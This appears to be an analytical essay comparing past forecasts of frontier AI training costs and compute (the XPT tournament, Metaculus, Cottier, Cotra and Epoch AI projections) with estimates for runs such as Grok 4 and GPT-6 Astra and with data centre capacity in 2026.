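Many participants thought that training costs had stopped rising. One team wrote that they had stayed around $10 million for several years, with AlphaZero, DeepMind's 2017 game-playing system, in the same range as PaLM, Google's 2022 language model. Another team pointed out that GPT-3 had cost only $4.6 million, while the trend implied a cost of $200 million to $1.5 billion for the largest run of 2021.

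The teams were thinking of the trend in an influential 2018 OpenAI post, which found that the largest runs were doubling every 3.6 months, or growing 10× a year. The second team noted that this would lead to a $200 billion run by 2023 or 2024, more than the total budget of the biggest companies. The teams were right that this growth could not continue, but they forecast almost no growth instead. Hadshar notes that later analysis with more data put the doubling time at about six months, or 4× growth a year.

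Training costs also seemed to be growing more slowly than they were, because GPT-4, the most expensive run, was still secret. Epoch AI estimates that it cost about $50 million to train in August 2022. If that estimate is right, the superforecasters' forecast of $35 million for 2024 was already too low when the tournament closed in October 2022.

Some teams expected a shortage of data to keep models small. DeepMind had recently shown, with a 70-billion-parameter model called Chinchilla, that developers were making their models too large for the amount of text they trained on. One team concluded that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than Chinchilla. Developers later found more data, and by 2024 Meta was training Llama 3.1 405B, which has almost six times as many parameters as Chinchilla, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. One team had doubted the argument because developers could also train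 on video and other kinds of data.

Others thought the money would run out. One team wrote that "the days of 'easy money' may be over," citing cutbacks at Meta and Google. Technology shares had fallen sharply in 2022, and Cotra became slightly less confident that year that anyone would train a billion-dollar model by 2025. ChatGPT came out a month after the tournament closed, and the cutbacks did not last.

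Another argument was that cheaper chips and better algorithms would offset the growth of models, so costs would level off or even fall after 2030. But for years, training runs have grown several times as fast as price-performance has improved. Developers have mostly used cheaper computation to train larger models, and have also increased their spending.

One team suggested that spending might be limited because few people thought it wise to run an experiment for more than a few months. The premise has held up fairly well, as Infobae reported that Astra's training took 90 to 120 days. However, OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs at once, so the time limit did little to reduce the cost.

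Forecasts above the medians mostly followed Cotra's approach of asking how much companies or governments could eventually afford, given the value of AI and the size of past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Some participants also expected competition between rich companies to push spending up. These arguments turned out to be the better guide, but the teams' discussions appear to have weakened their influence. According to a reader of the full tournament report who commented on Planned Obsolescence, the experts began with much higher forecasts than the superforecasters and lowered them after discussion, while the superforecasters raised theirs only a little.

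### How much of the error is excusable

The best defence of these low forecasts is that participants last changed them on 31 October 2022, before ChatGPT, before Microsoft's multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI and before the public knew much about GPT-4. That is reasonable for the 2024 forecast, which was too low by a factor of a few, but weaker for the 2030 one. As a commenter on Hadshar's post pointed out, Microsoft had already invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, roughly half of it as computing. That half alone was twice the superforecasters' 95th percentile for the cost of the largest run of 2030.

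The question was also hard to settle because there was no agreed source for the cost of the largest experiment. The rules provided for a panel of experts to decide if no authoritative figure existed. Some forecasters gave lower numbers because the most expensive runs might stay secret, although the rules counted unreleased models too. In 2020 Cotra guessed that the largest unreleased run cost two to eight times as much as the largest public one. Multiplying the superforecasters' 2024 median by that range gives $70 million to $280 million, which may well include the true figure. But leaving out secret runs would make the forecasts for every date too low by a similar factor, so it would not explain why the superforecasters expected so little growth between the dates.

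No participant gave a 90% interval for growth, although the figures of 6.4% and 11% a year look like the ends of one. The lower rate connects the median 5th percentile for 2024, $10 million, to the one for 2050, about $50 million. The higher rate does the same with the 95th percentiles, $70 million and about $1 billion. Both rates assume that spending stays at the same percentile from 2024 to 2050. If spending instead rose from $10 million to $1 billion, it would grow almost 20% a year, and if it fell from $70 million to $50 million, it would shrink about 1% a year. The participants' uncertainty about growth was therefore wider than the published range. Even so, 20% annual growth from the 2024 median of $35 million reaches only about $150 million by 2032.

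### Forecasters against simple trends

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares participants' forecasts on these questions with two simple algorithms, one that assumed no change and one that extended the current trend. Neither individual superforecasters nor individual experts beat either algorithm. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. There was weak evidence that the median beat the no-change algorithm, but no evidence that it beat the trend algorithm.

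The algorithms had an advantage, as the institute acknowledges, because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Spending on the largest training run changes fast, so a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong.

Extending the past trend would have been much more accurate than the superforecasters' predictions. Ben Cottier of Epoch AI estimated in 2023 that the cost of training runs had grown by 0.49 OOM a year, or 3.1×, between 2009 and 2022 (90% interval 0.37 to 0.56 OOM). Starting from $50 million for GPT-4 in August 2022, that rate gives about $1.3 billion by mid-2025, nearly three times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4. The low end of Cottier's interval gives about $590 million, which is close to the Grok 4 estimate. The superforecasters' medians give $38 million for the same date, too low by a factor of 13.

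Epoch AI's default range for annual growth in spending, 34–91%, was also too low. Spending grew about 120% a year, from $50 million in August 2022 to $490 million in mid-2025. Two personal guesses from the period did better than the XPT. Cotra expected a $1 billion run by 2025, about twice the estimate for Grok 4. Hadshar guessed $650 million, the midpoint between that figure and Cotra's more conservative $300 million, and called the choice somewhat arbitrary.

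The participants underestimated AI's abilities as well as its costs. On average, superforecasters gave a 9.7% probability and domain experts a 24.6% probability to the results that AI systems achieved on four tests, including a gold-medal score at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. However, they overestimated carbon capture. The median superforecaster expected machines to remove 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide directly from the air in 2024, and the median expert expected 0.60 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million.

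Forecasters sometimes overestimate AI progress too. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that they did so on one benchmark, where the best scores ended the year at around 80%. It would therefore be unwise to multiply every expert forecast about AI by the same constant. But every XPT median for spending on the largest run was too low, and the errors were far larger than for most benchmarks.

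### Metaculus

Metaculus is a website where anyone can enter forecasts, which the site combines into a community prediction. Its users have forecast the largest training run in both dollars and FLOP, and so far their forecasts have been much closer to the actual figures than those from the XPT.

In Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be*, the first part to resolve had a median forecast of $127.7 million, and the middle half of the community's distribution ran from $60 million to $214 million. The outcome was $178 million, well inside that range, but the median was about 30% too low.

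For the three later dates, the community's forecasts were:

| Date, in order | 25th percentile | Median | 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next | $222 million | $379 million | $566 million |
| After that | $625 million | $873 million | over $1 billion |
| Last | $919 million | about $1 billion or more | over $1 billion |

Epoch AI's $490 million for Grok 4 is already above the first of these medians, and Infobae's range for Astra includes the second.

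The distribution in the last row is of little use for 2032, because most of the disagreement about that year is over sums above $1 billion. The question's scale ends there, so users can give a probability that the cost will be higher but can't indicate whether they expect $2 billion or $200 billion.

Forecasting compute avoids the problem of deciding what counts as spending. Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used* measures runs in petaFLOPS-days. One petaFLOPS-day is the work a computer does in a day at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP. In the part that resolved, the median of 43 forecasters was 17,000 petaFLOPS-days (1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP), and the middle half of their distribution ran from 7,700 to 37,300. The outcome was 13,500 (about 1.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP), so this time the median was about 26% too high.

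That run was about 400 times smaller than Grok 4, so the result dates from an early stage of the growth in training compute. Forecasting a run a short time ahead is much easier than forecasting one eight years ahead, as XPT participants had to do. Metaculus users can also revise their forecasts when a company announces a new model, while the XPT's have been frozen since October 2022, which must explain part of the difference in accuracy. Metaculus's longer-running question, *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* (2022), stays open until 2123, and its parts for the early 2030s will be a fairer test of long-range forecasting.

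### The panels of 2025

More recent surveys have covered data centres and the pace of AI progress instead of the cost of a single run. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) regularly surveys AI scientists, people in industry, economists, policy researchers and superforecasters. Its November and December 2025 survey included a question on the total capacity of the world's hyperscale data centres, defined as sites of at least 100 megawatts. The International Energy Agency estimated that capacity at 36 gigawatts in 2024.

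In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert expected 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030, superforecasters 86 and members of the public 83. All three are well within the agency's projection of 62 to 108 gigawatts. The experts' figure implies growth of about 17% a year. That is much faster than the long-term growth that superforecasters expected in 2022 for spending on the largest run, but far slower than the 5× trend in run size.

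The two rates can be compatible only if the largest run takes a rapidly growing share of total capacity. Growth of 5× a year for six years multiplies run size by about 15,600, while capacity on the experts' forecast grows 2.6-fold. More efficient chips, longer runs and a bigger share of the world's data centres would have to account for the remaining factor of about 6,000. Hyperscale sites also do a lot of non-AI work, which leaves some room for the share to grow.

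The panel's 92-gigawatt forecast may be too low, because the panel seems to have underestimated AI progress elsewhere in the survey. The median expert expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hard problems on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, though that meant solving five problems out of only 15.

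In a separate 2025 survey, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, and the Forecasting Research Institute asked eight experts in AI forecasting and ten superforecasters how likely it was that "effective compute" would start growing three times as fast. Effective compute combines larger training runs with better algorithms. A model trained with twice the compute, using algorithms that need half as much, has four times the effective compute. To qualify, effective compute would have to grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

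The median expert gave this a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Both groups thought that a similar acceleration in physical compute was unlikely, and that faster progress would most likely come from the work developers do on a model after its initial training. When asked to assume that AI systems would outperform human researchers on open-ended research projects lasting a month, experts gave a median of 20.5% and superforecasters 18%. These estimates are rough at best, because there were 18 participants and some of their answers differed by several orders of magnitude.

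Their scepticism about physical compute is understandable. If a quantity grows 5× a year, tripling its growth rate on a logarithmic scale means growth of 125× a year. After two years at that rate, the successor to a $3 billion cluster would cost about $12 trillion, even if price-performance doubled every year.

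## The 2023 projection of a run costing 1% of US output by 2032

In January 2023, Ben Cottier extended the historical growth in training costs and projected that the largest run of 2032 would cost $233 billion, which was 1% of US GDP in 2021. He thought slower growth was more likely, with costs reaching $233 billion in 2040. Both forecasts appear in Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023). The 2032 projection is about 2,000 times the superforecasters' figure for that year, which was about $110 million based on their medians in a tournament that had closed three months earlier.

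### The extrapolation

Cottier estimated the cost of the final training run for 124 AI systems published between 2009 and 2022. Few developers had disclosed how many chips they used or for how long, so Cottier divided each run's FLOP count by the FLOP that a dollar of chip price buys over the chip's working life. Cottier calculated that figure from the chip's price-performance, a utilisation of 35% for every system and a working life of two years. The resulting amortised cost excludes electricity, staff and failed experiments.

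The costliest system was Minerva, a Google language model from June 2022, at $3.27 million. Across all the systems, cost grew by 0.49 OOM a year, or 3.1×. Cottier then counted the orders of magnitude between Minerva and the threshold:

log₁₀(233.2 billion) − log₁₀(3.27 million) = 11.37 − 6.51 = 4.86 OOM

4.86 ÷ 0.49 = 9.9 years, and 2022.5 + 9.9 = 2032.4

The 90% interval for the growth rate, 0.37 to 0.56 OOM, gives dates between 2031 and 2036. That range doesn't account for error in the starting cost, which was probably too low. Other published estimates for PaLM, which Google adapted into Minerva, ranged from $9 million to $23 million, compared with Cottier's $3.2 million. Cottier's estimate was lower partly because it used a price-performance trend that included gaming GPUs, while the data-centre GPUs in the sample gave about 2.5 times less speed per dollar.

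If costs grow 0.49 OOM a year, though, a tenfold error in the starting cost moves the date by only two years. Starting from GPT-4's cost of roughly $50 million in August 2022 instead of Minerva's $3.27 million brings the date forward to early 2030.

### Cottier's own forecast

Cottier did not expect 3.1× growth to last. A separate fit to the 25 largest systems since 2015 gave growth of only 0.2 orders of magnitude a year (1.6×), which would not reach $233 billion until 2047. That fit is weak evidence because an early outlier flattens it. AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing system from 2017, cost $1.5 million by Cottier's method, and no system in the data cost more for about four years. Cottier also pointed out that if the costs of the largest systems kept growing so much more slowly than those of the rest, the rest would overtake them.

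Blending the two rates gave 0.39 OOM a year, which would bring the cost of a run to $200 billion by 2035. Cottier thought this was between 10% and 50% likely, so he looked for a lower rate. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 forecast, in which spending slowed down after 2025, also supported a lower rate, as did a 2022 analysis by Lohn and Musser of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They had extended a faster trend and found that a single run would cost as much as US GDP before 2030, which they called implausible.

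Cottier cut the blended rate by a quarter in one version, to 0.3 OOM a year, and by half in another, to 0.2 OOM a year, to give more weight to Cotra's view. Cottier reports choosing the size of both cuts by intuition. At 0.2 OOM a year, the cost grows from $380 million at the beginning of 2025 to $233 billion in 2040, with a 90% interval of 2033 to 2062. The 0.3 OOM version starts from $200 million and reaches $233 billion in 2036.

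Cottier's doubt that anyone would spend so much by 2035 helped set the growth rate, so the 2040 date partly reflects that doubt. Cottier did expect growth above 0.3 OOM for a few years at some point, once AI had an obvious effect on the economy.

### Cotra's path and the 1% ceiling

The threshold of 1% of GDP also comes from Cotra, whose 2020 report estimated when a developer could afford to train an AI model with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. To do this, Cotra forecast the most that anyone would pay for a single run. Cotra expected this amount to grow quickly to $1 billion in 2025, then double every two years, a slower long-run pace, until it reached a ceiling of 1% of the GDP of the world's richest country.

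According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, Cotra based the ceiling on past megaprojects such as the Manhattan Project. Another Epoch AI estimate puts that project's peak annual spending at 0.4% of US GDP, or about $122 billion as a share of today's GDP, and NASA's peak budget during Apollo at about 0.8%, or $244 billion. Both peaks are below Cotra's 1% ceiling.

However, the Apollo comparison makes Cotra's ceiling look much lower than it is, because those percentages measure a government's annual spending on a whole programme, while the ceiling applies to the cost of one run. At Grok 4's ratio of cluster cost to amortised cost, a $233 billion run would need chips worth $1.0 trillion to $1.4 trillion.

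On Cotra's path, the largest run costs about $13 billion in mid-2032. Continued doubling would bring the cost to $233 billion around 2041, but her model reaches that figure later because GDP starts to limit spending around 2035.

### Two later growth rates

The follow-up study, *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), is narrower and more careful. Cottier and five colleagues studied 41 models that were among the ten most compute-intensive when they came out. They calculated costs in two ways, from the chips' loss of value and from rental prices, as Epoch AI later did for Grok 4. Costs grew 2.4× a year by the first method and 2.5× by the second, although rental prices gave costs about twice as high.

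The 2023 projection assumed that chips lose value as fast as newer ones improve, at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so a chip is worth 72% of its price after one year. A $26,000 chip would then cost a run about $0.96 an hour, before networking and electricity.

Both methods use the same chip-hours, so their agreement supports the prices but is little evidence that the chip-hours are right. The choice of models matters more, since excluding those trained on Google's TPUs, whose cost the researchers had to estimate, raises growth to about 3× a year.

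Cottier and colleagues estimate that training GPT-4 cost $40 million and that buying the hardware it was trained on cost $800 million. If the training cost grew 2.4× a year from $40 million, a run would cost about $1 billion by the start of 2027.

Epoch AI now publishes two growth rates for training costs. A data page still gives 2.4× a year for large-scale models, while the November 2026 edition of its dashboard gives 3.5×, without an uncertainty interval. The dashboard's trends in run size and price-performance together imply about 3.5× as well, but they start in 2020 and 2023, so they leave out the slower years after AlphaGo Zero. Starting from Grok 4's cost of $490 million in mid-2025, growth of 2.4× a year gives about $225 billion in mid-2032, almost exactly Cottier's original threshold. Growth of 3.5× gives $3.2 trillion, a tenth of current US GDP.

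### Where costs stand now

The table compares the forecasts with Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 and Infobae's range for GPT-6 Astra.

| Path | Mid-2025 | September 2026 | Mid-2032 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cottier's trend, from Minerva, 3.1× a year | $97 million | $370 million | $260 billion |
| Cottier's best guess, 1.6× a year | $480 million | $830 million | $12 billion |
| Cotra, 1.4× a year | $1.2 billion | $1.8 billion | $13 billion |
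| Cottier and colleagues, from GPT-4, 2.4× a year | $300 million | $860 million | $140 billion |
| Epoch AI's current rate, from Grok 4, 3.5× a year | $490 million | $2.1 billion | $3.2 trillion |
| Estimated cost of the actual run | $490 million (Grok 4) | $500 million–$1 billion (Astra) | |

Cottier's best guess was almost exactly right for 2025 and is still within the range for 2026. The 2.4× path, which started lower and has been catching up, is also within that range. The two are almost equal in September 2026, so it is not yet possible to tell from the data which is more accurate, but by 2032 they differ by a factor of more than ten.

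The 3.5× rate looks too fast for the past year, though the Astra figure is uncertain. Infobae assumed lower rents than the roughly $5.50 an hour that a B200 rented for in August. At the August rate, the same run would cost $1.2 billion to $1.6 billion, still less than $2.1 billion. OpenAI probably pays less than the market rate under long contracts.

A chart that Dror Poleg maintains from Epoch AI's database shows the record cost of a training run rising roughly tenfold between GPT-4's release in March 2023 and July 2026, or 2× a year. If Grok 4 set that record, the cost rose 2.7× a year for the first 28 months and the record did not change in the following 12. The database includes only some models, so a later, undisclosed run could easily have cost more.

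Cotra's $1 billion forecast for 2025 was about twice the estimate for Grok 4, a small error for a forecast made five years ahead. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 review of Cotra's report, calls the spending forecast "pretty close" and attributes the report's late dates for advanced AI mainly to underestimating progress in algorithms. The verdict is fair for the level of spending, but one year of ambiguous data is too little to judge the slowdown that Cotra expected after 2025.

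### The ceiling against 2026 spending

Investment in computing infrastructure reached 1.4% of US GDP in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7% before the AI boom, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. This is above Cotra's ceiling of 1% for a single training run, but the two aren't directly comparable, because the investment figure covers computers, data-centre construction and networking equipment across the United States, for all companies and purposes. Juniewicz (2026), in *The AI boom has doubled computing infrastructure's share of US GDP*, estimated the AI part at about 0.8% of GDP, when the estimate for the total was 1.5%.

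The share is larger when measured by what companies spend instead of what the country builds. *The Growth Impulse from the Data Center Boom* (Klein, 2026) found that Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle had about $150 billion in capital spending in the same quarter, equal to about 2% of US GDP. Some of that money goes abroad or to ordinary cloud services.

If Astra cost $1 billion, that is about 0.003% of GDP, roughly 1/300 of the 1% ceiling for a single run. The 2026 data show that private companies can raise AI investment to about NASA's peak share of GDP without a government programme. That weakens the case for treating 1% as a limit on the whole industry's spending, though Cotra never claimed it was one.

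A single run costing 1% of US output seems harder to reach. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) projects capital spending by the largest cloud companies at $770 billion in 2026 and over $1 trillion in 2027. A $233 billion run would need $1.0 trillion to $1.4 trillion of chips, which would use up all of that 2027 spending, including the money for buildings. For that to happen by 2032, either total spending must grow several times over or one developer must get a far larger share of it.

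### Revenue and the next step

For most of the years these trends cover, a training run was a trivial expense for the company. Minerva's $3.27 million was about a thousandth of one per cent of Alphabet's 2021 revenue of $257.6 billion. Google could raise that cost tenfold several times without needing the model to earn anything. A line fitted to those years measures how quickly companies chose to increase a small expense and gives no information about what they will do when it is large. Cottier named investment and revenue as an important topic for further work, and the 2024 study likewise notes that its $1 billion run is worthwhile only if the model is profitable enough.

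So far, revenue has kept up with compute spending. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. It spent $2.4 billion on serving customers and at least $5.9 billion on compute for training, research and internal use, about five times as much as a year earlier. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that total compute spending is growing 4× a year at Anthropic and 3× a year at OpenAI. Budgets growing that fast could support even the 3.5× path for a while.

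OpenAI projects $121 billion of compute spending and a loss of $85 billion in 2028, according to AI Central's *Race to a Trillion* (2026), which draws on documents that the Wall Street Journal published. Epoch AI estimates that about a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to the final runs of models it released. A tenth of the projected 2028 compute spending would be $12 billion. The 2.4× path from Grok 4 reaches about $7 billion in mid-2028, well below that amount. The 3.5× path reaches $21 billion, so a single run would take about a sixth of OpenAI's projected compute spending, which includes the cost of serving ChatGPT.

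A run on the scale projected for 2032 would be much harder to fund. A $1 billion run is about 2% of Anthropic's annual revenue at its mid-2026 pace of $46 billion. For a $233 billion run to take the same share, a developer would need about $11 trillion of annual revenue, more than a third of US GDP. A developer willing to spend a quarter of its revenue on one run would need about $930 billion a year, or 20 times Anthropic's mid-2026 pace. Anthropic's revenue would have to grow about 65% a year for six years to reach that level. That is far slower than its recent growth, but no company has ever had revenue that high.

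## Epoch AI's projection from power, chips and data limits

*Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, published by Epoch AI in August 2024, estimated how much electricity, how many chips and how much data a developer could obtain by 2030, and how large a training run these supplies would allow. Projections based on spending trends don't account for these limits. The paper concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. That is 400 times the compute used to train Grok 4 and about 10,000 times the compute used to train GPT-4. GPT-4 in turn used about 10,000 times as much as GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model.

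The figure also matches the existing trend. The largest runs in mid-2024 used around 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and six years of growth at 4× a year multiplies that by about 4,100, to roughly 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. So the study's main finding was that no physical limit looked likely to stop the trend before 2030.

All the estimates assume that a developer can get only about 10% to 40% of the available power or chips, because it has competitors and must also serve its customers. They also assume that a run lasts between two and nine months. With a given cluster, nine months allows 4.5 times as much computation as two, so the range of durations alone accounts for more than half an order of magnitude of the spread. The ranges in the table are 80% intervals from simulations whose inputs were partly Epoch AI's own guesses.

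| Limit | Supply in 2030 | Largest run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several sites | 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Chips | 20–400 million H100-equivalents | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |
| Communication delay | | 3 × 10³⁰ to 10³² |

### Electric power

Epoch AI expected power to be the tightest limit. Its calculation starts from Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained on 16,000 H100s. An H100 draws 700 watts, or about 1,700 with its share of servers, network and cooling, so the cluster needed 27 megawatts. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP is about 5,000 times larger. But Epoch AI expected chips to become four times as energy-efficient by 2030, 8-bit arithmetic to double that, and runs to last three times as long as Llama's 72 days. Together these cut the power needed by a factor of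 24, so the run would need about 200 times as much power as Llama's, or 6 gigawatts (GW), roughly the output of six nuclear reactors.

Epoch AI's range for a single site was 1 to 5 GW. The low end is close to Amazon's 960-megawatt nuclear contract in Pennsylvania, and the high end matches the 5 GW campus that Microsoft and OpenAI were reportedly discussing. Even at 5 GW, a training run would need more than 300 days to reach 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP. In 100 days it would reach about 7 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

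A developer that trains one model across several sites can draw power from more of the grid. US data centres had a capacity of about 40 GW in 2024, and Epoch AI assumed this would grow 15% a year to 90 GW in 2030. Non-AI computing would take about 60 GW of that. If the best-supplied company had a third of the remaining 30 GW and used 80% of its share for training, it could use 8 GW for one run. The sites would have to exchange updates to the model after every batch of data, but the fibre links Epoch AI expected by 2030 would support runs of at least 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP.

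Time is a bigger obstacle to supplying the power than money. Epoch AI estimated that building and fuelling gas plants for a 2030 cluster would cost about 40% as much as its GPUs. But new transmission lines take about ten years to complete, and new power plants were waiting an average of five years to connect to the US grid.

### Chips

A training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP lasting six months at 40% utilisation requires about 16 million H100-equivalents, measured by 8-bit performance. If one developer could get at most a fifth of the world's output, manufacturers would have to supply nearly 100 million.

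The study's median forecast was much higher, at 100 million H100-equivalents for a single run after subtracting competitors' chips and those that serve users. That would allow 9 × 10²⁹ FLOP in a little over four months. Epoch AI expected GPU production to grow 30% to 100% a year, limited by high-bandwidth memory and advanced packaging, the step that joins the memory to the processor. Silicon wafer supply mattered less, because two million H100s would have used only about 5% of the annual capacity of the TSMC production line that makes them.

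### Data and delay

The data limit comes from DeepMind's Chinchilla rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. Combined with the formula 6 × parameters × tokens, this gives a training compute of 0.3 × tokens² FLOP. Epoch AI estimated that the indexed web held about 500 trillion tokens of distinct text in 2024, enough for a run of 7.5 × 10²⁸ FLOP. A run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would need about 820 trillion tokens, more than the indexed web held.

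Images and video could make up the difference. Epoch AI counted roughly 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video online and valued each image or second at 22 tokens of text, which adds about 400 trillion tokens. But published methods for converting an image into tokens give values from 2 to 290, and nobody knows how much a model learns about language or reasoning from video. The data range therefore spans more than three orders of magnitude. It also excludes text written by AI models, which Epoch AI thought might remove the limit while roughly doubling the compute required.

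Communication delay limits the size of a training run, however many chips it uses. Each batch of data must pass through all the model's layers in sequence, forwards and then backwards, with the chips exchanging results at every step. Larger batches reduce the number of passes, but beyond a certain size the extra data adds little. Epoch AI assumed batches of 60 million tokens, the size people outside OpenAI think GPT-4 reached. With a delay of 120 microseconds per layer, the largest model that could finish training in nine months would have 700 trillion parameters and take 6 × 10³¹ FLOP. Slower links between servers would lower the bottom of the range to 3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, still 15 times the headline figure.

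### Why runs cannot keep getting longer

In its power calculation, Epoch AI assumed that training runs would become three times as long. It later found that the training time of frontier language models had grown about 1.4× a year since 2020, and argued that this growth would soon have to stop.

Suppose a developer wants the best possible model by a fixed date. An earlier start gives more days of computation, and a later start gives better chips and algorithms. If chips and algorithms together improve at a continuous rate g per year, a run that lasts T years achieves an amount of effective compute proportional to

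T × e^(−gT),

which is largest when T = 1/g. Epoch AI puts progress in algorithms at 3× a year and in price-performance at 1.35×, or 4.05× together. So g is ln 4.05, or 1.40, and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. Epoch AI's own median is also 8.6 months, with an interval of 6.1 to 14.2, and on the 1.4× trend runs reach it in May 2027 (90% interval August 2025 to September 2029). Faster progress shortens the optimum. If algorithms improved 6× a year, it would be under six months.

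Developers may already have stopped lengthening their training runs. The trend that reaches 8.6 months in May 2027 implies runs of about seven months in September 2026, but Infobae reported, without citing a source, that GPT-6 Astra, released that month, trained for three to four months.

Longer runs have supplied about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. While duration grows 1.4× a year, a developer can make its runs 5× larger each year with a cluster that grows only 3.6×. Once duration stops growing, the cluster has to grow the full 5× a year to keep the same pace. After three years it would be 125 times its original size instead of 46 times, so the developer would need 2.7 times as many H100-equivalents for the same run. The number of physical chips grows more slowly because each generation is faster, but its required growth would still rise from about 2.5× to 3.5× a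 year. If the cluster kept growing at 3.6×, training runs would also grow only 3.6× a year.

### The 2025 projections

Three studies in 2025 revisited the question, all involving Epoch AI staff and data. Their agreement with the 2024 study is therefore weaker evidence than agreement from independent teams would be, although their methods differ.

Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025), in *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, collected data on 500 computing clusters and fitted trends to those that were among the ten fastest when they began operating. Between 2019 and early 2025, the leading clusters' speed grew 2.5× a year, their hardware cost grew 1.9× and their power demand grew 2.0×. The fastest in March 2025 was Colossus, xAI's first large site in Memphis, which had 200,000 chips and $7 billion of hardware and needed 300 MW. If the trends continued, the leading cluster in June 2030 would have 2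 million chips and $200 billion of hardware, run at 2 × 10²² FLOP/s in 16-bit and need 9 GW. At 40% utilisation, it would perform 1.3 × 10²⁹ FLOP in six months, or twice that in 8-bit, which is close to the 2024 figure. Pilz and colleagues thought the chips and money could probably be found and that power was the most likely obstacle.

Epoch AI then worked with EPRI, a research institute for the electricity industry, on a forecast of power alone. They estimate growth in power by dividing growth in compute by growth in energy efficiency and in the duration of runs, and they expect growth in duration to slow to 10–20% a year. With middle values of 4.5× for compute, 1.4× for efficiency and 1.15× for duration, power grows 2.8× a year, compared with a historical trend of 2.2× for cluster power. At these two rates, the largest run in 2030 would draw between 4 and 16 GW. Much of the gap depends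 on how developers respond as runs lengthen more slowly. The higher rate assumes that they build clusters faster, while the lower one allows for slower growth in compute. The forecast doesn't test whether utilities could supply that much power.

Epoch AI's *AI in 2030*, which Google DeepMind commissioned, projected that the largest models of 2030 would take about 1,000 times the compute of the largest in 2025, on clusters costing around $200 billion. With Grok 4 as the baseline, that is 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP, 2.5 times the 2024 estimate. The report treats data as less of a constraint, because models that learn to reason by reinforcement learning generate much of their own. According to the report, the trend could break if investors' mood or regulation changes, if chips or energy run short, or if AI automates much of AI research, which would speed growth up.

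### The sites of late 2026

Epoch AI now tracks large AI data centres through satellite images, permits and company filings, so these projections can be checked against actual buildings. The last column of the table shows the training run that each site could complete in six months at 40% utilisation in 8-bit precision, if it did nothing else. IT power is the power available to the computing equipment. Cooling and other overheads add 20% to 40%.

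| Site | IT power | H100-equivalents | Six-month run (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, late November 2026 | 1,246 MW | 1.48 million | 1.9 × 10²⁸ |
| Stargate Abilene, same date | 824 MW | 1.02 million | 1.3 × 10²⁸ |
| New Carlisle, same date | 1,037 MW | 0.82 million | 1.0 × 10²⁸ |
| Colossus 2, early 2027 (projected) | 1,531 MW | 1.82 million | 2.3 × 10²⁸ |
| Hyperion, early 2028 (projected) | 1,632 MW | 4.14 million | 5.2 × 10²⁸ |

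The current figures come from Epoch AI's data centre database. Colossus 2 has about seven times the capacity that Colossus had 20 months earlier, while growth of 2.5× a year would have given 4.6 times. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026), SpaceXAI began clearing the land in February 2025 and had the first 239 megawatts running by October. But SpaceXAI shares the site with Anthropic and Cursor, so no single developer can use all of it for one run.

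Hyperion, Meta's site in Louisiana, is not yet operating. Epoch AI's *Meta Hyperion* (2026) projects more than twice as much computing per megawatt as at Colossus 2, because it expects more efficient chips. A 16-bit training run would probably gain less, since Nvidia's newest chips have improved mainly in lower-precision formats. Meta says that Hyperion will eventually reach 5 GW, the top of the 2024 study's range for one site, but Epoch AI has found no concrete evidence of that at the Holly Ridge site alone. The best evidence for a larger build comes from The Next Web's *Meta's $200 billion Hyperion data centre in Louisiana*, which reports a projected cost of more than $200 billion and ten gas-fired plants with a combined capacity of over 7 GW.

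No site that Epoch AI tracks comes close to the 16 million H100-equivalents needed to perform 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP in six months. However, Epoch AI found that the capacity of the largest site has grown 3.3× a year since August 2024. Errors in the data could put the true rate between 2.3× and 5.1×. Epoch AI expects the largest site's capacity to stay roughly flat until late 2027 and then return to trend. Growth of 3.3× a year from Hyperion's projected capacity would reach 16 million early in 2029, or later that year at 2.3×.

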